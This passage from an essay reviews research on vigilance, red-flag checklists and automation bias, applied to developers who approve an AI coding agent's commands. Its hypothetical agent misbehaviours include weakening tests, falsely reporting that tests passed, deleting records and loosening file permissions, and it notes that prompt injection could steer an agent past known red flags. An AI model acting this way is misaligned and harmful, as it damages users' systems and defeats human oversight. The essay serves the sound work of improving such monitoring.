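Experimenters have also tried to make effort more worthwhile partway through a task. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, rewards help, but only briefly. In *Response conflicts in visually guided movements under mental fatigue*, a motivational message shown for 20 seconds improved the performance of tired participants. As with Mackworth's telephone call, the message also gave participants a pause, which may explain the improvement. The paper argues that this is unlikely, since breaks of under ten minutes seldom improve performance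 on demanding tasks. *Give me a break!*, a meta-analysis, supports that as a general rule, but there are exceptions, including a rest of less than two minutes in an experiment described below.

Few researchers now expect a single explanation to be enough. Klein and Feltmate think each is partly true and that several usually operate at once. Lupiáñez and colleagues reach much the same view. A reminder that works on a bored monitor could therefore fail on an exhausted one.

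### Brief interruptions that bring the goal back

Ariga and Lleras proposed the fading-goal explanation in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused* (2011). People soon stop feeling the clothes on their skin because the sensation never changes. Ariga and Lleras suggested that a goal kept active without a pause fades in a similar way, and that briefly dropping it would prevent this.

They gave 84 people a repetitive visual task lasting 50 minutes. The University of Illinois' *Brief diversions vastly improve focus, researchers find* describes the four groups:

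- One group did the task and nothing else.
- Another memorised four digits beforehand and had to respond if any appeared during the task. The digits came up twice.
- A third group had the same instructions, but the digits never appeared.
- The last group saw the digits and had orders to ignore them.

Performance declined in every group except the one that had to respond to the digits. Two brief interruptions had apparently prevented any decline over 50 minutes. Seeing the digits without responding to them had no effect, so on this evidence a reminder that a monitor can ignore is unlikely to help. The benefit came from having to do something else and then return to the main task. It can't have come from repeating the instructions, because the digits were unrelated to the main task's purpose.

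The result is striking, but with 84 people in four groups there were only about 21 in each. Later work has been less favourable. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, ran two larger experiments, with 266 and 521 students. Participants watched for ovals that appeared slightly farther from the centre of the screen than usual. Partway through, they spent 1.76 minutes resting, doing a different task or simply carrying on. The table gives sensitivity before and after, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

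| Activity during the interruption | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.915 → 0.931 | 0.860 → 0.913 |
| Remembering letters | not tested | 0.859 → 0.882 |
| Watching for a letter | 0.910 → 0.886 | 0.867 → 0.871 |
| Remembering positions | not tested | 0.863 → 0.853 |
| Carrying on with the ovals | 0.908 → 0.883 | 0.874 → 0.831 |

Changing tasks did not always help, which suggests that putting a goal aside is not enough to refresh it. In the first experiment, the performance of people who switched to watching for a letter declined as much as that of people who never stopped the original task. In the second, none of the groups that switched tasks declined significantly, but only rest produced a significant improvement. The tasks most like the original one helped least, and Helton and Russell took this as support for the view that performance declines because mental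 resources are exhausted.

These studies differed from the 2011 experiment. Their sessions lasted four to seven minutes instead of 50, and their interruptions were sustained work, whereas Ariga and Lleras had asked for two quick responses. A short switch of task might still help in a long, dull session. But the claim that it eliminates the decline is based on one small group, and it would be unwise to design a briefing around that claim.

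### Tasks and people that show no decline

Detection often falls over time, but far from always. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* compared people who had 16 targets in each block of trials with people who had only two. As the session went on, the share of targets missed fell from 29% to about 17% when targets were frequent, but rose from 40% to as much as 76% when they were rare. The 76% figure is rough because it rests on two targets a block, but the opposite trends show that time alone doesn't reduce detection. The decline also depends on how demanding the task is. In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, people's success at holding back a habitual response fell from 59% to 50% under high demands, but barely changed under low demands, going from 65% to 66%.

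Results are least consistent for tasks that depend on meaning, which are the ones most like reading a command. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, mentions a 1984 experiment in which detection fell when people applied a simple rule to pairs of digits but rose when the rule was more complicated. Another team could not reproduce the rise.

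Their own experiment asked 180 people to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, four numbers showed the activity on four servers, and participants pressed a key if the numbers looked high enough overall to suggest an attack, as they were on 20% of occasions. After 12 minutes, detections and false alarms had each changed by about one percentage point or less. To see what lay beneath those figures, Gyles and colleagues used a model that amounts to this:

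P(object) = (1 − L) × A + L × G

L is the share of decisions made during a lapse, A is the chance of objecting when paying attention, and G is the chance of objecting by guesswork during a lapse. Lapses rose from 5% to 7%, and people became less likely to guess that there was an attack. They also got better at judging the numbers, which offset some of the loss. Twelve minutes is short, though other tasks have shown a decline in that time.

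Results are also mixed when people do two things at once. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 people track a target in a driving simulator while responding to signals. Whether and when performance declined depended on the measure used and how fast the signals came.

High stakes may protect people from the decrement. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity did not decline over time. They also discuss the psychologist Hancock's argument that experimenters create the decrement by imposing a dull task on people who would never choose it. Hemmerich and colleagues answer that drivers of automated cars and people doing military surveillance show it too. Hancock and Hemmerich's group can both be right, since those tasks also require people to watch something they do not control.

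### From clock hands to commands

Approving an agent's actions should be easier in some ways than watching Mackworth's clock, because a permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it, while a skipped step on the clock is gone in a second. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline for signals that persist, and Hemmerich and colleagues report that people do better when they can set their own pace. In a 40-minute task, Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018, *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*) found that having to compare each display with something in memory made the decline steeper only when slow answers counted as errors. Tired people may often be able to judge but need more time, which a developer facing a prompt can take.

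But the default response works against them. Someone who drifts off while watching the clock reports nothing, whereas someone who drifts off while answering prompts is likely to press "yes", because that is what they have been doing. In this respect the work resembles Schwartzman and colleagues' digit task, where participants pressed a key nearly every time and had to stop themselves on rare occasions.

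Ordinary lapses still seem too rare to explain the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers. If a lapse always ends in approval, G is zero in the formula above. Raising lapses from 5% to 7%, as in the cybersecurity task, would then lower a detection rate of 17% only to 16.6%. People would have to lapse on about 72% of prompts for it to fall to 5%, and nobody's mind wanders that much by accident in a short experiment. Deliberate skimming could produce such a figure, and so could a growing belief that the next command will be as harmless as the last fifty. People in laboratory vigilance tasks have little reason to skim because they have no other work to get to, whereas a developer who skims gets the payment service fixed sooner.

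The clock is a better model for watching an agent run. Output scrolls past without requiring a response, and a dangerous step can finish before the watcher looks up. It is a poor model for reviewing finished code, which remains available for the reviewer to test.

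## Specific red flags versus a general warning

Suppose the developer remembers all three red flags and checks every command against them. At prompt 120, the agent asks to make every project file writable by anyone. This would remove an error but also let any other user of the machine tamper with the payment code. The command deletes nothing, reveals no secret and touches no test, so the developer approves it. The third premise has failed because the action matches nothing in the briefing.

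The developer might have approved the command even without a briefing, in which case the list made no difference. But looking for deletions, secrets and tests may instead have drawn the developer's attention away from the permission change. That would be displacement, in which a monitor follows a briefing and overlooks what the briefing leaves out.

A general warning such as "watch for anything unsafe" covers every danger but gives the monitor little to look for. Anthropic's help pages list specific signs for its browser agent but give a mostly general warning for Cowork.

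### Particular objects and vague categories

Similarly, a radiologist who examines a scan for pneumonia should also report a tumour, but often overlooks it. In *How did I miss that?*, Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017) studied this problem in the laboratory. Participants memorised three categories, such as furniture, and pictures of three specific objects, such as a particular rabbit. After scoring perfectly on a memory test, they searched displays of 4 to 16 objects for any of the six targets. They missed 9% of the specific objects and 27% of the items from the categories.

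A second experiment varied how common each kind of target was. Twelve people each searched 600 displays, half of which contained a target:

| Share of targets that came from a category | Particular objects missed | Category items missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 9% | 23% |
| 80% | 17% | 14% |

When both kinds of target were equally common, people still missed category items more than twice as often as particular objects. The gap was widest when category items were rare, and it disappeared only when they were four times as common as the particular objects. Even the rarest category items appeared in 10% of displays, but only 1% of the agent's actions in the developer's session are harmful.

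People search by comparing what they see with a mental description of the target. If they have memorised a picture of it, they know its colour and shape and can skip most other objects. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that a known colour guides attention fairly accurately, but that threats in an X-rayed bag can be black, blue or orange. A category such as "furniture" is an even vaguer description. Wolfe and colleagues also suggest that people learn from experience when to give up a search. If the easy targets are quick to find, people may stop before they have looked long enough for the hard ones.

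According to *Attentional Control via Parallel Target-Templates in Dual-Target Search*, people are often slower and less accurate when they search for two targets together than when they search for each separately. The size of this effect depends partly on how similar the targets are, and the developer's three red flags have little in common.

Forgetting does not explain the misses. In *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020) regularly showed participants an object with a red box around it and asked whether it was a target. Participants recognised 98% of the boxed category targets but still missed about 30% of the ones they had to find themselves. Asking a separate question about the categories did not help, as people spent only about a second on the extra search. Misses fell to about 18% only when participants had to answer yes or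 no for each of the six targets, which took about 8.5 seconds per display.

These experiments used pictures rather than commands, but their results may also help explain why a weakened test is easier to miss than a deletion. A weakened test is more like a category, since an agent can remove a check, loosen it or skip the whole file. "Anything unsafe" is broader than any category in these experiments.

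### What radiologists miss while looking for something else

In an experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths called nodules. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 did not notice it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review by Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), adds that more than half of those who missed it had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on something else.

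In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) asked 50 radiologists to mark lung nodules in a series of scans. The last scan also showed a breast tumour 9.1 cm across, which 33 of them (66%) failed to report. Years of experience did not predict who would report it. Another 30 radiologists had a short list of possible abnormalities, including a breast mass, when they read the same scan, and only one missed the tumour.

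That comparison probably overstates the benefit of naming the tumour. The second group saw two scans instead of seven, did not have to mark nodules and had the list in front of them when they answered. Hults and colleagues describe a study that more closely resembles a briefing. Radiologists doing a routine reading overlooked known lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two other radiologists, told to look for that type of lesion, found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60.

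The gorilla study is limited evidence against red-flag lists, because marking nodules was the radiologists' main task, whereas the developer's main task is the repair. Fixing the payment bug may therefore do more than the list to make the developer miss the permission change. These studies suggest that people find a thing much more easily once someone has named it. They don't show displacement, because neither the gorilla study nor the tumour study included people who examined the scans without a set target.

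### Auditors with and without a questionnaire

Research on auditors has compared people who have a list of red flags with people who don't. In 1989 the accounting researcher Karen Pincus asked practising auditors to judge the risk of fraud in a company's accounts, some with a red-flag questionnaire and some without. Those with the questionnaire considered a wider and more uniform set of warning signs. They judged the risk about as well as the others when there was no fraud, but less well when there was fraud. Asare and Wright found a similar result in 2004, when they gave 69 auditors material from a real fraud case. Auditors with a standard checklist rated the risk lower than those without one.

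Pincus's experiment is more informative than Asare and Wright's. Asare and Wright used only a fraudulent company, so their checklist may have made auditors less suspicious of all companies, fraudulent or not, which would be a change in the response criterion. Pincus found a difference only where there was fraud, which looks more like a loss of sensitivity. One plausible explanation is that a long questionnaire yields many reassuring answers, which outweigh the few alarming ones. In that case, the auditors noticed the warning signs but gave them too little weight.

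Lists also vary in quality. NC State's *Study IDs Best 'Red Flags' Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud* reports that the benchmarks auditors use most are less effective at identifying fraud than some they use less often. Explaining what a flag is for may help. In an experiment in the thesis *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, auditors identified more of the relevant fraud risks when prompted to connect the red flags with the goals of the company's managers. The colleague could do something similar by explaining that an agent can get a failing test to pass either by fixing the code or by weakening the test.

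### If-then plans

A monitor can also turn a red flag into a plan, such as "if the agent edits a test, I read the change". Psychologists call this an implementation intention. It links a cue to a response, whereas an ordinary goal, such as "I will watch for weakened tests", specifies neither. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer explain in *Goal Implementation* that a plan makes the cue easier to notice and the response more automatic.

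In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants. People with a plan did 0.65 standard deviations better than people with only a goal. If results follow a bell curve, about 74% of people with a plan do better than the average person without one. In the 11 studies about remembering to act, the difference was 0.54 standard deviations. By 2024 there were 642 tests, with average effects of 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the outcome. Effects were larger when people were highly motivated, rehearsed the plan and used the if-then wording.

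Some of the experiments that Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer review are encouraging for monitors. Plans made people respond faster to the right cue without making them more likely to respond to similar but wrong ones, so the plans did more than lower the threshold for responding. Plans still sped up responses when people were also doing a demanding task, as the developer is while debugging.

There is less evidence on how long the benefit lasts. Participants in one experiment still recalled the cues in their plans better than other cues two days later, but recalling a cue is easier than acting on it. In another study, 64% of women with a plan examined their breasts for lumps, compared with 14% of those without one. That shows people can carry out a plan on a later occasion, but the women did not have to apply it to one harmless case after another, whereas the developer may read ten edited tests,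 find nothing wrong and stop reading them.

Some of the clearest evidence of displacement also comes from research on if-then plans. Parks-Stamm, Gollwitzer and Oettingen asked people to listen to a story and type the first letter of every five-letter word. All participants learned that "Laura" and "mouse" would come up, but only some made plans for those words, such as "if I hear Laura, then I will press L". The planners caught more of the two words and fewer of the other five-letter words, which made up half of the total. Both groups had the same goal and information, so the plans themselves must have drawn attention away from the other words.

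A follow-up experiment found no such drawback. People had to notice words beginning with D, which is easy, and then count the letters, which is harder. This suggests choosing a cue that is easy to spot, such as a file name containing "test". The harder work of judging the edit comes afterwards. The plan would still miss an agent that leaves the test files alone but changes a setting so that the tests never run.

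### When a general warning helps

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, compared a general instruction with lists directly. They gave 150 developers 160 lines of code to review, with two security flaws. One wrote a user's password to an error log, and the other used an outdated method to protect stored passwords. The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups:

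| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 46% | 61% |
| Focus on security, with a 22-item checklist | 46% | 57% |
| Focus on security, with a 7-item checklist | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but its own counts, 28 of 41, give 68%.)

Braz and colleagues say that reviewers who focused on security were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. Averaged over both flaws, the detection rate rose from 12% in an ordinary review to 54% with the security instruction alone, which is more than four times as high. Neither checklist added a detectable benefit, although both contained items about these flaws and the shorter one contained nothing irrelevant. Many who missed the outdated method said they hadn't known it was unsafe, so they may not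 have recognised the problem even when a checklist named it.

This is good evidence that a few words can change what people catch right after reading them. It doesn't show whether the effect lasts three hours into a session, because each person did only one review, immediately after reading the instruction. The results also leave out false alarms, so the effect may partly reflect reviewers becoming more willing to object to everything.

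"Focus on security" is also more specific than "watch for anything unsafe". Several reviewers who didn't get the instruction said they had concentrated on other things, such as the structure of the code. The instruction gave the others a different task. A developer told to "watch for anything unsafe" presumably intended to do that already, so the warning may not change how they read a command. The best argument for a list is that a named red flag at least tells them what to check.

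People can miss dangers even when they are looking for them. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* summarises an experiment by Pammer and colleagues in which participants saw photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and judged whether each was safe to drive on. More than half did not notice an adult or child standing close to the road, and 10% missed a child running towards it. Someone who can take their time over a prompt may miss less. But Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers had plenty of time, and many still responded to a general warning with generic checks. General warnings about automation bias could fail for the same reason if they don't tell people what to do differently.

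### Two briefings for the payment repair

The table compares the colleague's three red flags with "watch for anything unsafe" on five harmful actions. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above, since nobody has run this comparison. They apply only if the developer is reading the prompts.

| Harmful action | Would the three red flags catch it? | Would the general warning catch it? |
|---|---|---|
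| Deleting a folder of payment records | Yes, if the prompt shows the deletion | Probably, because a deletion looks dangerous anyway |
| Writing a customer's password to a log that outsiders can read | Probably | Probably not, because it looks like ordinary error handling |
| Weakening a test | Sometimes, if the developer reads the edit closely | Probably not, because it looks like part of the repair |
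| Making every file writable by anyone | Probably not | Perhaps, if the developer knows what the command does |
| Falsely reporting that all the tests passed | Probably not | Probably not |

The false report is hard to catch because it comes without an approval request that the developer could refuse. The developer would have to rerun the tests, and an if-then plan such as "if the agent reports success, I run the tests myself" could prompt that.

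Whether a list is worthwhile despite displacement depends on how much of the harm it covers. Suppose it raises detection of the listed harms by g percentage points and lowers detection of the others by l points. If s is the share of harmful actions that the list covers, the overall change in detection is:

s × g − (1 − s) × l

The list does more good than harm if s is greater than l ÷ (g + l). With a hypothetical gain of 30 points and loss of 10, the list would only need to cover more than a quarter of harmful actions. This calculation treats all harms as equally serious. It is also less reassuring if someone is steering the agent through prompt injection, because an attacker who knows the common red flags can avoid them.

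The search experiments suggest that people would still mostly find the named items if the list ended with "and anything else that looks wrong". Describing normal behaviour might work better. Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, found that people became better at detecting threats in bags after learning to recognise harmless contents instead of particular threats. The colleague could say that the repair should change only the payment code, and that anything outside it is a reason to stop. The request to change every file in the project would then stand out, though a weakened payment test might not. This is a guess based on training with X-ray images, which takes far longer than a half-minute briefing.

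### How many red flags?

No study here establishes an ideal number of red flags. Memory is probably not the main limit, at least for concrete targets. Wolfe and colleagues report that people can search for any of 100 memorised pictures, and that search time grows with the logarithm of the number of targets, so going from three targets to six adds about as much time as going from six to twelve. But people cannot easily memorise 100 categories, and the category experiments that Wolfe and colleagues describe used at most eight.

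Shortening a list may not help much. When Nartker and colleagues reduced the targets from three objects and three categories to one object and one category, people missed 26% of the category items, compared with 30% before. In the code review, reviewers did about equally well with the 7-item and 22-item checklists, although with around 40 people per group, a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

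Professional lists can be much longer. Moyes and colleagues (2006), in *Internal Auditors' Perceptions of the Effectiveness of Red Flags*, asked auditors to rate 42 signs of fraud, and the security checklist that Braz and colleagues shortened originally had 78 items. Lists that long are impractical if a monitor has to answer every item for every action, the procedure that reduced misses in Nartker and colleagues' experiment. Each answer in that experiment took about 0.87 seconds. At that speed, three red flags would add about nine minutes to the developer's 200 prompts, and 42 would add two hours. Monitors would usually need longer, because commands take longer to judge than the pictures used in the experiment.

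## When a reliable agent teaches monitors to disregard a warning

Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system in the weeks before the first fatal US crash involving it, in 2016. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes the email he wrote afterwards, in which he said he had felt so comfortable that he missed exits while dealing with emails and calls. He added, "I know, I know, not a recommended use."

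McNeill remembered the warning, and a better list of red flags would not have helped. The car had been driving well, so watching it no longer seemed necessary. A developer who approves a deletion because thirty earlier ones were harmless is in the same position. In both cases, the fourth premise, that objecting seems worth the trouble, has failed.

### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers call it complacency when people don't monitor an automated system closely enough because they expect it to work. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people spent four half-hour sessions on a flight simulator, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants had to catch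 those themselves. Its reliability stayed the same for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were much worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed.

People watched for malfunctions very well when that was their only task, however reliable the routine was. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having something else to do. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) came to the same view in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. The developer, who has a payment bug to fix, may be more prone to complacency than someone whose whole job is to watch the agent, though that person may be more prone to boredom.

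Automation bias, or trusting a system's output too much, leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the system didn't point it out. For example, a developer might not notice that the agent dropped a column from the payments database because the agent's summary left it out. A commission error is following the system's wrong advice despite contradicting information. A developer might let the agent delete "an old build folder" even though the path in the command leads to the payment records. Approving a harmful action is usually closer to a commission error, because the agent proposed the action and the evidence against it is often in the prompt.

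### What a warning did in two NASA experiments

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each made eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick and had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Skitka warned this group that the aid could miss events and give wrong directives, but that the map and gauges were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong directive on another six.

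Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events that the aid missed. Students without it overlooked an average of 0.18 (3%) of the same events. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Forgetting can't explain this. At the end, every student with the aid recalled that the instruments were accurate, and only three of the 40 described the aid as fully reliable. They relied on it heavily even though they underestimated it, thinking on average that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%.

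One possible reason is that students felt the aid let them hand over responsibility. Those who felt this more strongly made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. The link with perceived reliability is less clear. In Skitka's table, students who thought the aid failed more often made somewhat fewer errors, but the paper's text describes the opposite relationship.

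The second experiment tested stronger briefings. It involved 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, who each made four flights with a similar aid. All of them heard that the aid could miss events and give wrong directives. Skitka varied what else they learned beforehand:

| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid's directives against the instruments | 3.84 |
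| You must check every directive | 3.31 |
| People rely too much on such aids and make omission and commission errors; you must check every directive | 2.59 |

For half of the students, the word "Verify" also appeared with every directive. It had no detectable effect, and neither did having a second person help monitor. The word appeared with both right and wrong directives, so it didn't help students tell which ones to doubt. They may also have stopped noticing it, as people tend to with repeated signals.

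Students who were taught about automation bias followed about a third fewer wrong directives than students told only that they could check. Skitka reports that they also did better than students who had to check everything (2.59 versus 3.31), but that is less certain. If each instruction went to 32 individuals or pairs, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

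None of the measures detectably reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six, even though students in the third group had learned how to prevent them by watching the instruments when the aid was silent. People can check a wrong directive, but when the aid misses an event, nothing prompts them to check, so they have to think of it themselves, as with the non-focal cues described earlier.

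This null result is only weak evidence that the briefing had no effect, because the number of omission errors varied widely between participants. With 32 individuals or pairs per instruction, the experiment would have missed a true reduction of one third about seven times in ten. It can rule out that the briefing eliminated omission errors, but not that it prevented some of them.

The third instruction is close to the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Students who had just learned about the bias still followed 43% of the wrong directives. If the flights were as long as in the first experiment, the four flights together took little more than half an hour, so the students had hardly had time to forget the briefing.

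### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

Skitka's students may not have looked at the right gauge. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) studied drivers who were looking in the right place. Across three experiments, 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable assisted car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag.

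The drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and reminders to supervise it. The reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers did not understand that they needed to act. They had presumably come to expect the car to handle whatever was ahead.

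The problem seems to have begun before the obstacle appeared. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) reviewed the complete drives of 54 of these people and identified three patterns in their earlier behaviour associated with crashing.

The 28% shows how far the instructions and reminders fell short, but it doesn't show how many crashes they prevented. It also shows that outward signs are a weak measure of attention. A company could confirm that its developers open every permission prompt and scroll to the end, and some of them might still approve a deletion they should have rejected.

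In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (2021), Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin told some of their 96 drivers that a car's steering assistance was highly capable and others that it was limited, regardless of what it could do. On public roads, drivers who had heard that it was highly capable were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, whatever its real ability. They were still doing so on the test track just before a surprise event, in which either the car drifted out of its lane or a slow vehicle suddenly appeared ahead.

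So what people hear beforehand can still affect how they behave later in a drive, but it had no detectable effect on how quickly they responded to the surprise. Several drivers in every group left the braking for the slow vehicle entirely to the cruise control. Reassurance may also be easier to act on than a warning, since it allows people to do less.

### Telling people that a system makes mistakes

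More recent experiments have tested warnings in office work and image analysis. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs with the help of an AI dashboard. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it failed to recognise an academic title.

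One group read only a description of the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and was told to check all relevant information before deciding. A third group read that European data-protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning.

The warning about errors led to more checking on at least some measures. For the first job, people who had read the warning opened an average of 15 detailed pages about the applicants, compared with 8 in the group given only the description. But they did not choose significantly better. They picked an average of 4.39 suitable applicants out of five for each job, while the other group averaged 4.10 for the first and 4.46 for the second. They also rated their own decisions more highly. Telling people that they were responsible had no detectable effect on checking or choices.

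The task was too easy for the warning to improve scores much, since every group averaged more than four out of five. Across all the groups, people who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better (correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second), so the extra checking might have helped on a harder task. But the correlations could also mean that more capable people check more, in which case getting everyone else to open more pages would help less. Each task lasted ten minutes at most, so the experiment cannot show whether people would still have been checking after two hours.

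A warning can also give the actual error rate. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 people search sonar images for mines with an aid that was right 83% of the time. The aid raised false alarms on 12% of the mine-free images in one block and 24% in another. Participants who did not know about the change became more willing to report a mine when the aid raised more false alarms. Those who knew the rates kept a steadier threshold for reporting one and trusted the aid more, but they were no better at telling images with mines from those without.

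### Living through a failure

A warning seems to have more effect on people who have seen the system fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid sounded an alarm when a fault occurred and diagnosed it. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter gave them feedback on the faults they had detected.

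The students then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group seemed to have learned from one miss during the work what the second had learned from two in training. The evidence is thin, because it comes from 23 people and the percentages imply groups of about ten.

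People also seem to learn which function fails, rather than that the whole system is fallible. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, about 74% of the students acted on the diagnosis, and having experienced missed alarms made no difference. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training instead of missing alarms. Those participants later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid raised no alarm. Similarly, a developer whose agent once deleted the wrong folder would probably start reading deletions closely but keep approving edits to tests as before.

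Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, looked at how long the effect lasts. They gave 88 engineering students a similar task. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. All of them then saw either five correct diagnoses, over about 30 minutes, or 20, over about two hours, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many acted on that last diagnosis:

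| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Across both columns, an early failure cut the error rate from 20% to 5%, but nearly all of the difference comes from the shorter sessions. After two hours, three people in one group and two in the other made the error, which is too few to show whether the benefit had lasted or worn off.

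Records of what the students checked are more encouraging. In the two-hour sessions, those who had seen an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% among the others, and this difference did not shrink detectably over time. Their trust in the aid gradually recovered as it kept getting things right. Russell and colleagues' drivers similarly kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel more after the surprise event, although they did not report trusting the car significantly less. Asking monitors whether they trust an agent is therefore a poor way to find out whether they are checking it, since they may keep checking even after they say they trust it again.

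Manzey and colleagues also stopped the simulation to ask what participants had seen. Of the 11 who accepted the last wrong diagnosis, six hadn't looked at every necessary reading, and four had looked but couldn't correctly report what the readings showed. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. This complicates the idea that monitors weigh up a warning and decide to ignore it. An expectation that all is well can also weaken attention, so that the second premise fails along with the fourth. Telling such people to check would do little, because some of them were already checking without taking in what they saw.

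### Can instructions prevent automation bias?

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This still looks right if "prevent" means "eliminate". No instruction described here came close to eliminating the bias, and some people who experienced failures during training still made the errors the training was meant to prevent.

Some instructions did have an effect. Skitka's lesson about automation bias reduced commission errors by about a third, and Kupfer and colleagues' warning increased checking. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, only the warned group heard that similar systems had made errors. In Skitka's experiment every group knew that the aid could fail, so that knowledge can't explain why one group did better. That group was also taught how people rely too much on such aids, which errors result and how to avoid them.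 Orders to check, reminders of responsibility and the word "Verify" had no detectable effect by themselves. This evidence comes from only two experiments, one of which found no improvement in the final decisions.

Training does more than a verbal warning, at least when it includes real failures. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, all the students received the same verbal warning, but those who had also experienced a missed alarm were far less likely to overlook the next one. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, people likewise found more hidden defects after learning which of their earlier solutions had been wrong. The 2010 conclusion is too pessimistic about this kind of training, though the studies behind that judgement are small and none followed people beyond a single working session. Planted test cases are one way to expose monitors to failures during real work.

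### When skimming is reasonable

Relying on an automated aid can also improve overall performance, as it did in Skitka's first experiment. Students with the aid responded correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. They made about 11 fewer errors on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly and about six more on the 12 that it missed or got wrong. Relying on the aid left them worse off only if an error on those 12 events mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as an error on the others.

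The case for skimming gets stronger as harmful actions become rarer. Suppose one action in 2,000 is harmful and a careful reading takes 20 seconds. A developer monitoring the agent who reads every action carefully then spends 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours, for each harmful action. Careful reading also misses some harmful actions, so the time for each one caught is longer. A developer who skims instead may have understood the briefing and made a sensible decision about it.

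Whether it is sensible depends on the damage. Careful reading is worth the time when

p × g × L > t × w

Here p is the prevalence of harmful actions, and g is how much careful reading raises the chance of catching one, compared with skimming. L is the average loss when a harmful action gets through, t is the extra time per prompt and w is the value of that time. If the developer's time is worth $90 an hour, 20 seconds cost 50 cents. The other figures in this table are also only illustrations:

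| Prevalence | Gain in detection from careful reading | Average loss above which reading pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 percentage points | $100 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 50 percentage points | $2,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 10 percentage points | $10,000 |

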